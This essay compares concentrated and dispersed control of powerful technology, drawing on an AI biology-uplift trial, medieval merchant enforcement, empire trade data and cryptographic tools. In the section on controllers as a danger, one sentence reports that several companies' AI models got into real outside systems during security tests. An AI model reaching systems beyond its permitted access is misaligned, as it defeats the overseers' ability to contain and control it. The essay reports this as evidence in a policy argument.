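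The trial is good evidence that AI in 2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within two months. Much of the skill is tacit, and the models also made mistakes. The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, or about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills. So few people finished that it could not rule out a large effect on completion.

Volunteers also had equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. Bostrom suggests controlling access to such things directly, for example by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. That would centralise decisions about who gets DNA without centralising decisions about who may use AI.

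### When the controller is the danger

Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, people might never get the chance to try anything better. A surveillance system built for emergencies would carry the same risk, even if its builders never intended oppression. A small group planning to seize power would also have only one institution to capture. In August 1991, the leaders of the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear strike.

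Reducing the number of actors does not help much if those who remain are dangerous. Bostrom cites one estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, though other scholars think the risk was always very low. A 50% chance of war over forty years is about 1.7% a year. If each actor posed an annual risk of one in a million, it would take about 17,000 actors to produce the same risk as those two governments.

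Central controllers can also fail by accident. Buterin notes that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, although its origin remains disputed, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real outside systems during security tests. These companies would probably keep their access if governments restricted the most capable AI.

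### Which facts would decide between them

Concentrating access is safer only if it removes more risk than the controller adds. In the table, 1,000 actors create a yearly risk of 0.1%, so a single controller would have to fail catastrophically less than once in a thousand years to be safer. With 100,000 actors, the controller could be almost a hundred times more likely to fail and still be safer. The comparison depends on how many actors could cause a catastrophe alone, what share of attempts defences would stop, how likely the controller is to fail, and whether people could recover from either kind of disaster.

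Restrictions must also last long enough to justify their drawbacks. Open models trail closed ones by months, so keeping a model private mostly gives defenders time to prepare. That time is valuable if they use it to fix flaws, but much less so if no adequate defence exists. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the balance between attack and defence depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards for using AI. Governments can therefore change some of the conditions that determine whether dispersed power is more dangerous.

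The evidence so far from computer security does not justify keeping advanced AI permanently in a few hands, because good practice still stops most attacks and victims can usually recover. A temporary head start for defenders is easier to justify. The case for restriction is stronger in biology, where a single successful attack could kill millions, but restricting materials and a few dangerous abilities would address that risk more directly than restricting all advanced AI.

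Where some central control is necessary, Bostrom and Buterin both want to divide it. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that works only with permission from several independent parties, much as Buterin's chips need approval from three bodies. Dividing control makes abuse harder, but rival governments would have to agree on the rules and follow them even when they could gain by breaking them.

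## How distant traders kept agreements without a common court

Governments that agree on rules for dangerous technology have nobody above them to enforce those rules. Medieval merchants had a similar problem when they sent goods to distant ports, where they could not watch the people who sold for them or easily sue them. Much of this trade still went well. Some economists think this was because merchants shared news about who could be trusted, while some historians of the period think courts mattered far more.

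### The merchant and the overseas agent

Suppose a merchant in Fustat, now Old Cairo, wants to sell flax in Palermo. He can sail with it himself, or save months by sending it to an agent there. The agent can then sell the flax for 100 dinars, report a price of 70 and keep the difference. The merchant may hear nothing for months, and even an honest agent might report a low figure, because goods could get wet, thieves could take some and port officials could demand bribes. Economists call this an *agency problem*, in which one person acts for another who cannot fully observe what he does.

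Courts were a weak remedy for merchants whose agents cheated them. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economist Avner Greif describes a case from 1095. An agent who had received 70 dinars reported losing 50, enough to support a middle-class family for well over a year. The merchant was certain that the agent had cheated him but could not sue.

An agent may still be honest if honesty pays better. Suppose he can steal 100 once, after which nobody will employ him, or stay honest and earn 10 a year more than he could in other work. He cares less about later income, so he counts each year's money at 0.95 of the value of the year before. Honesty is then worth

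10 + 9.5 + 9.03 + … = 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200,

which is more than 100, and he stays honest. With a yearly discount factor of 0.8, honesty is worth only 50, and he steals. The factor reflects more than impatience, since an agent who expects a war to end the trade also has less future income to lose. An agent about to retire has almost none.

### How a boycott makes honesty cheaper

The threat in the example is severe because no merchant will hire an agent who has stolen. If only the merchant he robbed turns him away, he may soon find work with another. The table shows how much a merchant must pay an agent each year, above what the agent could earn in other work, to make theft unprofitable.

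| When a thief finds a new merchant | Yearly pay needed, discount factor 0.95 | Yearly pay needed, discount factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The next year | 100 | 100 |
| After five years | 22 | 30 |
| Never | 5 | 20 |

A complete boycott therefore lets merchants employ a patient agent for less than a quarter of what they would have to pay if thieves could work again after five years. But it requires merchants to refuse to hire a thief even if he stole nothing from them and may be very good at selling flax.

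Greif's *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) models why a known cheat costs more to keep honest. Suppose that each year one working relationship in five ends for innocent reasons, such as a bankruptcy. An agent with a good reputation finds another merchant at once, so 5 a year is still enough to keep him honest. A cheat whom nobody else will hire loses all his future pay when the relationship ends. Staying honest is therefore worth only 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.8), or about 4.2, times his yearly pay, so his employer has to pay him 24 a year. Merchants prefer the agent who costs 5, even if the cheat is no more dishonest by nature.

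This works only if merchants expect each other to take part. If they all expect others to hire cheats, a cheat has as much to lose as anyone else and costs no more to employ, so nobody has a reason to avoid him. Two groups with the same laws and goods could therefore settle into different habits, one avoiding cheats and the other hiring them.

### The Maghribi traders

Greif argues that one group of merchants, the Maghribi traders, did organise such a boycott. They were Jews from the Muslim west, mainly North Africa and Sicily, who traded from Spain to Constantinople in the eleventh century. Historians know them mostly from the Cairo Geniza, a room in a Fustat synagogue where people left discarded papers that might contain the name of God. The room also held everyday writings, and the historian Moshe Gil published 818 letters and other documents of the period's Jewish merchants.

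Greif calls the traders' arrangement a coalition. In his definition, which Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) quote in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, members employed only other members as agents and never employed one who had cheated a member. An agent who cheated a known cheat did not count as a cheat. Greif also suggests that old agents stayed honest because sons inherited their fathers' place in the coalition, so a father who stole just before he retired would ruin his son's prospects.

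The model also explains why such a group would stay mostly closed, even without a rule against outsiders. Other members are unlikely to hire an outsider later, so he gains little from a good reputation among them. Like the known cheat, he would have to be paid about 24 a year instead of 5. Members would therefore hire an outsider only when he offered some unusual advantage.

In *The Maghribi traders* (2012), Greif compares these predictions with the evidence. About 15% of the letters' content concerns how other traders behaved, as expected if merchants needed that news. He also found that 71% of the Maghribis who appear repeatedly acted both as merchants and as agents for others, compared with 21% in twelfth-century Genoa. A merchant-agent had more to lose, because traders who owed him money could withhold it if they thought he had cheated.

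### Did the traders rely on courts?

The economists Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reject almost all of this. Drawing on Gil and on S. D. Goitein, the other leading scholar of the Geniza, they argue that the traders used courts routinely. Traders had courts draw up partnership deeds, certify letters and appoint people to collect debts abroad. Jewish courts heard most of their disputes, but traders could also turn to Muslim judges, and the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Edwards and Ogilvie also argue that partnerships with Muslims were common enough to show that traders could rely on people outside the supposed coalition.

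They add that news travelled too slowly and unreliably for a boycott to work. For example, two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. But in the worked example, delay alone makes little difference. If the thief kept earning 10 a year for three more years before the boycott began, theft would be worth 127, still well below 200. Delay matters much more if he can rob other merchants before the boycott begins. Stealing another 100 the next year would bring the total to 195, and a third theft the year after would bring it to 285.

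False accusations are a harder problem. Traders often disputed what others said about them. If a boycott ended when the accused paid compensation, a dishonest merchant could accuse an innocent agent to get money. One trader told his partner that he would never have joined him if he had listened to what people said.

The two sides disagree most sharply about five cases that Greif used as direct evidence. In one, from 1055, Abun ben Zedaka in Jerusalem complained that anyone who so much as said "five times five" would hear that Abun had stolen a Maghribi gentleman's money. Greif wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily stopped employing Abun. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that the letter went to Alexandria and mentions no merchants in Sicily, and that only one correspondent had stopped replying. They also thought that Abun's accusers had taken him to court. Greif replies that the word translated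 as "court" means a hall where people gathered, and that Abun later wrote that nobody in the area would go into business with him. The letters are good evidence that gossip damaged Abun's business with people he had not wronged, but they don't document a boycott that reached Sicily.

In another case, from about 1040, a creditor's accusations against Yahya ben Musa, a Tunisian trader, became known, and people who owed money to Yahya's late father withheld it. Edwards and Ogilvie stress that they did so only when a formal power of attorney arrived from Egypt, and that a judge then settled the matter. Greif answers that the accuser had already appealed to the court several times without getting paid, and that he threatened to expose Yahya to Jewish communities "in east and west". Both points are persuasive. The power of attorney seems to have made the accusation credible, and other traders then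 punished Yahya.

Greif also finds at most four disputes between Maghribi merchants and agents that reached a Jewish court, and none that reached a Muslim one. Among at least 550 partners and agents, he finds between six and ten Muslims, or 1–2%. In Genoa, by contrast, at least 18% of the value that merchants sent abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164 went with non-Genoese agents. These shares are strong evidence that the Maghribis mostly dealt with each other. The small number of lawsuits is weaker evidence that they did not rely on courts, because a court that deterred cheating well would also have few cases to hear, as Greif says. Similarly, a threat of boycott that deterred cheating would rarely be carried out, so the rarity of boycotts in the letters is not strong evidence against his account.

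The two sides moved closer together than their language suggests. In the published version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped to enforce contracts, though it had no clear membership and operated alongside the law. Greif says that courts publicised cheating, helped to define it and settled disputes over debts. Goldberg (2012), a historian of the same merchants, describes them using both gossip and legal mechanisms.

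A Maghribi trader's reputation mattered even among people he had not dealt with, and it helped merchants trust agents more than a thousand miles away. But nobody has shown that the whole community boycotted cheats, which is the claim that made the Maghribis famous, or that the traders could have managed without courts. Those courts did not need a single ruler, because a Jewish trader was subject to Jewish law in any Muslim state. The Jewish court in Fustat, for example, could send its findings to Qayrawan in Tunisia, about 1,300 miles away.

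### A judge who keeps records

When a community grows too large to keep track of cheats through gossip, its members can ask someone to do it. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) model such a person in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*. Their model is named after the *law merchant*, the customary commercial law of medieval Europe, which merchants are often thought to have administered through their own judges.

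In the model, each side earns 1 from an honest trade. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, traders can stay honest even when no pair meets often, because a cheat's next partner punishes him. But if no two traders ever meet twice and none knows anything about the others' past, everyone cheats. The judge solves this problem in six steps:

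1. Before trading, each trader pays the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. If neither has one, they trade.
3. A trader who has been cheated can pay to complain, but only if he checked his partner first.
4. The judge investigates and awards damages if the complaint is true.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. The judge cannot force him.
6. The judge records any unpaid judgment, and traders who see it refuse to deal honestly with the cheat.

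The third step gives traders a selfish reason to check. Without it, each would be tempted to save the fee and let others do the checking, and a cheat could carry on undetected.

The damages have to fall within a certain range. They must cost the cheat at least what he gained by cheating, and give the victim at least what it cost to complain. They must also cost the cheat no more than his future trade is worth, or he will refuse to pay. If checking costs *Q* and the discount factor between trades is δ, future trade is worth

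(1 − *Q*) × δ/(1 − δ).

One example in the paper only just satisfies all these conditions. An honest trade earns a profit of 1, and checking costs a third of that. With δ at 0.9, future trade is worth 9 times the remaining 2/3, or 6, which is the most a cheat would pay to keep trading. Cheating earns 7 instead of 1, so damages must cost the cheat at least 6. Half of this is lost in moving the money, leaving the victim 3, exactly what it costs to complain. If checking cost half the profit, future trade would be worth only 4.5, so the cheat would leave without paying and victims would have no reason to complain.

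The judge needs no soldiers, because other traders impose the penalty by refusing to deal with the offender. But a judge who controls everyone's reputation could threaten to damage an honest trader's reputation unless the trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some threats of this kind, though they do not claim it can survive all of them, because a judge's business is valuable and depends on a reputation for honesty.

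### Who enforced contracts at the Champagne fairs?

Milgrom and colleagues were thinking of the Champagne fairs, held in what is now north-eastern France. The fairs were the centre of Europe's international trade for much of the thirteenth century. Merchants there often promised to deliver or pay later, and a cheat could go home before anyone noticed.

The history of the Champagne fairs does not fit the idea that private judges enforced contracts there. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that public institutions enforced the contracts, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. A column on Naked Capitalism (2015) says that the fairs had no private judges and that a dedicated public court sat throughout each one. Almendares (2025) notes in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North,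 & Weingast* that some researchers doubt the law merchant existed as a single legal code.

This seriously weakens the claim that the fairs prove international trade can do without public courts. It weakens the model less, because the model requires only that the judge keep honest records and that traders consult them. Milgrom and colleagues accepted that the judge might be a local official, and that the local lord could appoint judges and tax the trade. The merchants also came from places with many different rulers, so the public court at the fairs did not have authority over all of them at home, but whoever ran the marketplace could still help strangers trade there.

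### What private enforcement requires

Two merchants who trade with each other every year can do without any of this, since each can punish the other by refusing to trade again. The other arrangements let people rely on someone they may deal with only once, but they require more than the threat of lost trade.

| Requirement | Two traders who deal repeatedly | Reputation within a group | A judge with records |
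|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each recognises the other | Names, home towns and relatives tie people to their past | The judge can match a person to a record |
| Record of conduct | Memory and accounts | Letters, gossip and court papers | A list of unpaid judgments |
| News of cheating | Only the victim needs it | It must reach people who might hire the cheat | Traders ask before each deal |
| Penalty | The other trader stops dealing | Many members stop dealing | Everyone who checks the record stops dealing honestly |
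| Limit on size | Both must expect to keep trading | News must travel, and members must agree on what counts as cheating | Checking and complaining must stay affordable |

Punishing a cheat usually depends on being able to identify him, which is easy to overlook because Maghribi traders were so readily identifiable. A trader's name often showed where his family came from, and his correspondents knew his relatives. When Abun was trying to restore his reputation, he signed himself "al-Qabisi", after his North African birthplace. A cheat who can take a new name escapes both gossip and the judge's list, unless people also distrust strangers.

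A group can be too small for reputation to work, since losing the business of three merchants who rarely trade is not much of a threat. As the group grows, reputation works better at first because each member has more future trade to lose. But 50 traders form 1,225 possible pairs and 1,000 form 499,500, so it soon becomes impossible for everyone to follow what happens in each pair.

Even a small gap in the boycott can then ruin it. The agent in the earlier example can steal 100. He earns 10 a year and has a discount factor of 0.95, so staying honest is worth 200 to him. If, after stealing, he has a 5% chance each year of finding a permanent job with a merchant who has not heard about the theft or does not care, theft is worth about 197, and he stays honest. At 6%, theft is worth about 206, and he steals. In a large port, where many merchants don't read each other's letters, his chances would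 probably be much better.

Mixed groups have more gaps of this kind, because merchants with different languages, laws and religions hear different gossip and may disagree about whether an agent who sold too early was dishonest or unlucky. They also have less reason to believe a stranger's accusation. Greif thinks this is why the Maghribis' methods suited a close community but not the impersonal trade that grew up in Europe, where he believes merchants such as the Genoese relied more on law. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that Italian and Dutch merchants also put pressure on each other through family and friends, and that European naval power and a rival Muslim monopoly can explain the Maghribis' decline.

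Reputation spreads power unevenly. It can free merchants from dependence on a ruler, but each then depends on the good opinion of the others, who may believe a false accusation. A capable newcomer may never get the first job that would earn him a good name if nobody can vouch for him.

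## What empires added to trust between distant places

Merchants who rely on reputation, as the Maghribi traders did, can deal only with people whose past they can learn about. *Trust at a distance* is harder because it means having good reason to rely on someone you do not know, cannot watch and cannot take to a common court. An empire can at least provide the court. Some people conclude that, before modern tools, distant parties could trust each other on a large scale only if one power ruled both.

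If so, large-scale trade between strangers depended on concentrated power. One large and lasting trade between places with different rulers would refute the claim, provided the traders relied on each other's promises and did not just swap goods on the spot.

### What one ruler could supply

*Rise and Fall of Empires in the Industrial Era* (Bonfatti and Coşar, 2022) defines empires as large territorial states that impose common institutions throughout their territory. A merchant with the same ruler at both ends of a journey might be able to sue a cheat at either end, pay in the same coins, write in the same language and weigh goods by the same standard. Soldiers could keep bandits off the roads, and warships could keep pirates off the sea. Officials in one province could also arrest a thief who had fled from another, which a boycott cannot do.

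According to a column on VoxEU, an economics site, the Mongol conquests made trade across Central Asia more stable for about a century. The column also gives the example of Athens, which depended on grain from what is now Ukraine. The alliance that paid for the Athenian navy to protect the grain route grew into the Athenian Empire. In that case the trade came before the empire, so the fact that empires traded a lot does not prove that they created the trade.

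### Trust, preference and force

Suppose a colony buys French cloth for 95 pounds because British cloth costs 100. If its rulers in London put a 10% duty on French cloth, the price rises to 104.50 pounds and the colony switches to British cloth. If they ban French ships, it has to switch whatever the price. Either policy increases trade with Britain without increasing trust. Trade would grow because of greater trust if British sellers became willing to deliver before payment, knowing they could now sue in the colony's courts.

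Trade statistics do not separate these causes. They also miss trust that produces no trade, as between two wheat exporters with nothing to sell each other. Payment terms would be a better measure, because a seller who gives a year's credit relies on the buyer far more than one who takes silver on the spot. The large studies of empire and trade measure the value of goods traded, so they offer only indirect evidence of how empires affected trust.

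### How much more did empires trade?

Economists usually estimate an empire's effect on trade with a *gravity model*, which predicts the trade between two places from their size and the distance between them. They then check whether places in the same empire trade more than the model predicts. *Trade and Empire* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2008) used more than 21,000 observations of 880 pairs of countries and colonies between 1870 and 1913. It found that belonging to the same empire roughly doubled trade, though estimates of the increase ranged from 54% to 486%, depending on the method.

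They also estimated how much extra trade went with several things that empires tended to provide.

| Link between two places | Extra trade | What it mainly changed |
|---|---|---|
| A shared currency within an empire | 17–371% | Cost of making payments |
| Preferential tariffs | 26–168% | Price of rivals' goods |
| A customs union | 20–131% | Price of rivals' goods |
| A common language | About 20% | Ease of dealing, and perhaps trust |

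The table omits courts because Mitchener and Weidenmier had no measure of how well courts enforced contracts. They also acknowledge that some trade between colonies and their rulers may have been coerced. Their results are good evidence that empires increased trade, but weak evidence that they did so by helping strangers trust each other.

Tariffs cannot be the whole explanation, though. Britain charged almost nothing on imported manufactures and mostly let its colonies trade with foreigners on equal terms, yet its empire also traded more than the model predicts. Mitchener and Weidenmier cite research showing that British colonies could borrow at lower interest rates than other countries. Interest rates reflect trust more directly than trade does, but Britain guaranteed the colonies' bonds, so lenders may have been trusting Britain.

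*Distance, Empire, and British Exports Over Two Centuries* (Jacks, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2020) goes back much further, following British exports to 86 destinations from 1700 to 1899. The team digitised more than 7,000 pages of customs ledgers, many handwritten. In their model, an empire coefficient of *b* means that exports to a place inside the empire were *e^b* times as large as exports to a similar place outside it.

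| Period | Coefficient, roughly | Exports compared with a similar place outside the empire |
|---|---|---|
| Early 18th century | 2 | 7 times as large |
| Late 18th century | 3 | 20 times as large |
| Late 19th century | 1 | 2.7 times as large |

In the eighteenth century, the Navigation Acts tightly regulated colonial commerce, and the East India Company controlled British trade with India and China. The company had lost both monopolies by 1833, and Britain abolished the Navigation Acts in 1849. Colonial courts stayed open, but empire's effect on trade was by then much smaller, which suggests that regulation had produced much of the earlier effect. American independence also contributed to the decline by taking a major customer out of the empire.

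Jacks and his colleagues also compared each destination only with itself, before and after it joined or left the empire. This removes lasting differences between places, such as a good harbour, but places whose status never changed add no information. By this method, the effect peaks at about fivefold between 1760 and 1780. In the early 1700s and the 1800s it is small enough to be due to chance.

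The same ledgers contain the best evidence against the strong claim. Only 27.6% of British exports went to the empire in 1700, when news travelled no faster than a horse or a sailing ship. The share peaked at 46.9% in 1780, when more than half of Britain's exports still went to places it did not rule, and was 34.4% in 1899. The territory that became the United States took an average of 9.3% of British exports between 1700 and 1780, and 13.7% between 1820 and 1899, after it had left the empire. Much of that growth came from its rising population, and Americans still shared a language and a legal tradition with Britain.

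### What happened after independence

Colonies' trade with their former rulers declined gradually after independence. If they had traded only because they had to, that trade should have collapsed at independence. Head, Mayer and Ries (2010), in *The erosion of colonial trade linkages after independence*, used trade data for almost every country from 1948 to 2006 and found that, on average, trade with the former ruler changed little at first but was about 65% lower after 40 years. Trade between former colonies of the same empire fell by a similar amount, while their trade with other countries fell by about 20%.

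Mauritius and Réunion, two islands in the Indian Ocean, illustrate the pattern. Britain took both from France in 1810 but gave Réunion back five years later. Réunion is still French, and the ratio of its trade with France to its trade with Britain is still about 50 times what the sizes of the two economies would predict. Mauritius favoured Britain even more strongly when it became independent in 1968, but by 2000 that preference had disappeared from its exports.

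Head and his colleagues think trade declined slowly because of the loss of "trading capital", meaning institutions and networks of people who know where to buy and sell. As the merchants who had traded within the empire retired, nobody fully replaced them. This fits the timing better than coercion does, and would also explain why former colonies traded less with each other. But plantations and railways built to supply the ruler's market also wear out slowly, so the timing alone does not show that the cause was a loss of trust. Where independence came through war, trade collapsed at once, though after about 55 years the total loss was much the same as elsewhere.

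To check that other trends had not caused the decline, Head and his colleagues invented colonial histories for nine countries that had never been colonies, pairing Bhutan with Belgium, for example. Trade between these pairs did not fall comparably after the invented independence dates.

Gokmen, Vermeulen and Vézina (2020) looked for much older traces of empire in present-day trade, using data on 168 empires over 5,000 years. They gave each pair of countries a score for "imperial capital", which rises by one point for every year the two spent in the same empire and shrinks by 0.1% a year. Pairs with twice the score trade about 10% more today. A shared legal system, language or religion explains up to half of the link.

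Imperial capital shrinks by 0.1% a year, or only 4% in 40 years, whereas Head and his colleagues found that trade with the former ruler falls by 65% over that period. Both findings can be right if some of what empires leave behind lasts much longer than the rest. A merchant's contacts disappear within a generation, but people may keep a language or a legal code for centuries. If so, some of what an empire supplies can keep helping strangers after the empire is gone. The older evidence is less certain, however, because peoples who already had much in common may have been more likely to come under the same ruler.

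### Merchants who crossed political borders

Nearly four thousand years ago, merchants from Assur, a city on the Tigris in what is now Iraq, carried tin and cloth by donkey to Anatolia, in modern Turkey, and brought back silver and gold. Michel (2014) reports that they settled in some forty towns and traded there for just over two centuries. Several hundred lived at Kanesh, about six weeks' journey from home. Assur had perhaps 5,000 to 8,000 people and no army that could protect its merchants in Anatolia.

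It relied on treaties instead. Local kings let the Assyrians settle and travel safely, and in return took about 3% of the tin and 5% of the cloth as tax. Suppose fifty caravans a year each carry goods worth 100 and pay 4 in tax. A king who seizes one caravan gains 100 but may lose 200 a year from then on. Most kings would do better to keep the treaty, unless they expected to lose power soon.

The merchants did have a common authority among themselves. Their assembly at Kanesh judged disputes, and they could appeal to the city assembly in Assur. The city assembly could also seize the houses of people who owed the city money. With that backing, investors entrusted gold to a trader for about ten years at a time. The Assyrians could make complex agreements with each other, but they needed a new treaty with each new kingdom. The treaties could also exclude other traders. One required a king to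 hand over any Babylonian traders who entered his town, so that the Assyrians could kill them.

The Jewish merchants of Livorno, in Tuscany, had less in common with some of their trading partners. They exchanged Mediterranean coral for Indian diamonds with Brahmins in Goa, according to a Sephardic Horizons review of the historian Francesca Trivellato's book *The Familiarity of Strangers*. Trivellato studied more than 13,000 letters from one firm, Ergas and Silvera, which operated in the first half of the eighteenth century. The firm's partners used letters to choose reputable agents and keep track of them. In London they preferred a prominent merchant to their own relatives.

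That choice fits another review of the book, the Primo Levi Center's *The Familiarity of Strangers*, which says that merchants could not take trust for granted even among kin. The review adds that lasting trust across religions did not end prejudice. Livorno's merchants trusted particular people to sell diamonds without coming to trust Hindus or Christians in general.

This is a strong counter-example, but an empire still played a part. Portugal ruled Goa, and the goods passed through Italian merchants in Lisbon, so two of the three parties lived under Portuguese rule. That rule did little to help the Jews of Livorno, since the Inquisition persecuted Jews in Portugal's territories. The trade was also slow. Ships took about six months to sail between Lisbon and Goa, so it suited small, valuable goods that could bear the delay.

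The Armenian merchants of New Julfa, a suburb of Isfahan in Persia, built a network that stretched from Amsterdam to Manila in the seventeenth century. They gave goods or money to travelling agents in return for most of the profit. The agents usually came from New Julfa and had families and reputations there to lose. Relying on these ties let the merchants trade under many rulers, but it limited whom they could employ. They also depended on the shah's goodwill, and heavy demands from a later shah ruined many merchants in the 1740s.

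Armenians could also use foreign courts. Calafat (2015) describes two Armenians who sued two Jewish diamond dealers in Livorno and Pisa between 1624 and 1626, after the theft of 23 diamonds. Greek middlemen had taken part in the dealings, and Calafat argues that speaking a common language was crucial to building trust between communities. A local court would hear foreigners, so the Armenians did not need to share a ruler with the dealers' community.

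*Hawala*, a way of sending money that is still widely used in South Asia and the Middle East, can work without courts. A worker in Dubai gives a broker the equivalent of 1,000 dollars, and the broker asks a colleague in Pakistan to pay the worker's family. The worker has to trust only the local broker, who now owes the colleague 1,000 dollars. If other customers send 900 dollars the other way, the brokers have only 100 left to settle. They keep their promises to each other because each needs the other's future business, and often because they share relatives or friends.

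Hawala works well partly because the deal is simple. Money is interchangeable, and the family knows within a day or two whether it has arrived. A five-year contract to build a bridge gives people far more to disagree about. Brokers also limit how much credit they extend to each other, and many governments restrict hawala because criminals can use it to hide money.

### Treaties and arbitration

Modern companies can make such complex contracts across borders without a common ruler. A Kenyan buyer and a South Korean shipyard can agree that private arbitrators in London will settle any dispute. If the shipyard loses and refuses to pay, the buyer can ask a court to enforce the decision in a country where the shipyard has property. The New York Convention of 1958 commits more than 170 countries to enforcing such decisions, with limited exceptions.

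Arbitration still relies on force, but many separate states supply it. It is too expensive for small deals and of little use against a company whose property is out of reach of cooperative courts. Disputes between states are harder to resolve this way because no bailiff can enforce a ruling against a government. Britain paid the United States 15.5 million dollars after losing an arbitration in 1872 over warships built for the Confederacy, but China rejected a 2016 ruling in favour of the Philippines over the South China Sea.

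Treaties may themselves depend on a dominant power. *Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) collects 77,000 international agreements from 1800 to 2020 and finds that countries make more treaties when there is a hegemon, a state powerful enough to draw others towards its policies. It also finds that treaties tend to come before growth in trade. This does not prove that treaties cause trade, because countries may sign them when they already expect to trade more. *Empires and Globalization* (O'Rourke, 2025) argues more broadly that international trade always rests on political institutions. Treaties are such institutions, and states can make them without one state ruling the rest, even if a hegemon makes agreement easier.

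### Could strangers manage without an empire?

Bonfatti and Coşar treat the lack of a common ruler as an added cost of trade. In their model, differences in law, language and institutions make foreign manufactures τ times as expensive, unless buyer and seller belong to the same empire. If a farming region joins the empire of one industrial country, its people's standard of living rises by

((τ^(σ−1) + *n* − 1)/*n*)^(β/(σ−1)) − 1,

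where *n* is the number of industrial countries, β is the share of income that people spend on manufactures, and σ measures how readily they switch between different countries' goods. Let τ be 1.5, β be 0.5 and σ be 3. The gain is then 22% if only one country has industry, 6% if five do and 1.5% if twenty do. An empire gives cheaper access to one industrial country, which matters less when a region can buy from many.

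The model assumes that people can trade without a common ruler, so it cannot prove that they can. But Britain's exports and the Assyrian caravans show that the assumption is reasonable. The model also leaves out trade agreements, which would make an empire even less valuable.

"Could not" is therefore too strong. Without a common ruler, distant parties usually had to accept higher costs, deal within narrower groups or make simpler agreements. Even that is only a tendency, since Livorno's merchants dealt across three religions and Britain sold most of its exports outside its empire. Traders often needed an authority that could punish a cheat, but it did not have to rule both ends of the journey.

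## What cryptography can prove between strangers

Before an authority can punish a cheat, it has to know what the cheat did. Maghribi traders had courts certify their letters so that distant readers could be sure who had written them. Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information, can prove who wrote a message without a court. It can also prove that a claim is true without revealing the evidence.

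But "can I trust this stranger?" is several questions. Suppose a buyer in Kenya wants to order a ship from a South Korean yard she has never dealt with.

| The buyer's question | Tool | What she must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent this offer, and has anyone altered it? | Digital signature | The key belongs to the yard, and nobody has stolen it |
| Did the yard fix its price before seeing rival bids? | Hash commitment | The yard will open its bid |
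| Is a claim about the yard's accounts true? | Zero-knowledge proof | Whoever supplied the figures was honest |
| How much does the yard owe its lenders in total? | Joint computation | The lenders entered their true figures |
| Which program is the yard's computer running? | Hardware attestation | The chip maker is honest, and nobody has tampered with the chip |
| Will the yard deliver? | None, though a program can hold the payment | The yard will build the ship |
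| Is the yard competent and well-meaning? | None | Everything |

### Signatures

A digital signature uses two keys. The yard keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Here is RSA, one of the oldest schemes, with tiny numbers:

1. The yard picks two secret prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the number 3. From the primes it works out a private number, 7.
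2. It runs its offer through a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short number. Say the result is 4.
3. It raises 4 to the power 7 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
4. The buyer raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4. She hashes the offer herself, also gets 4, and accepts the signature.

If someone changes the price on the way, the hash will almost certainly change too, and the check will fail. To forge a signature, an attacker would need the private number, which is easy to find here by splitting 33 into 3 and 11. Real RSA keys use products more than 600 digits long, which nobody knows how to split. Many newer systems use elliptic curves, which rely on a different hard problem and allow much shorter keys.

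A signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact text, but not that the text is true. If the agent in Palermo had signed his report, the merchant could have proved that the agent claimed a price of 70 dinars, but not that the flax had sold for 100. That would still have helped in court, because the agent could not have changed his story later.

### A sealed bid without an envelope

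Now suppose three yards bid for the order, and each fears that the buyer will leak its price to a rival. They can use hash commitments:

1. Each yard writes down its name, its bid and a long random number, hashes all three together, and publishes only the hash.
2. When every hash is in, each yard reveals what it wrote.
3. Everyone hashes what each yard revealed and compares the results with the published hashes.

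A yard cannot change its bid after seeing the others, because it would have to find a different bid with the same hash. With a good 256-bit hash function, even a cheat who prepares two bids in advance needs about 2^128 attempts to find a pair with the same hash. At a thousand billion billion attempts a second, that would take about 11 billion years.

The random number keeps the bid secret. Without it, if bids were whole thousands between 10 and 50 million dollars, a rival could quickly hash all 40,001 possibilities and see which one matched. Including the name stops a yard from copying a rival's hash and later its bid. But a yard that regrets its bid can refuse to reveal it, so the buyer may want a deposit from each bidder, which somebody has to hold.

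*The Transformer and the Hash*, an essay on who governs data centres, argues that anyone can use pennies' worth of computing to encrypt data so that a billion-dollar data centre cannot break the encryption. If that holds, owning most of the world's computers does not let a company or government read everyone's secrets. It could still get them in other ways, such as hacking someone's phone or threatening its owner.

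### Proving a claim without revealing why it is true

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose the yard wants to prove that it knows a secret number, 5, without disclosing it. It has published the square of the number, 25, and all sums again use remainders after division by 33. Each round goes as follows:

1. The yard picks a random number, say 7, and sends the remainder of its square. Since 49 leaves 16, it sends 16.
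2. The buyer tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the yard reveals 7, and the buyer checks that its square leaves 16.
4. On tails, the yard reveals 7 × 5, which leaves 2. The buyer checks that 2 squared, which is 4, matches 16 × 25. That is 400, which also leaves 4.

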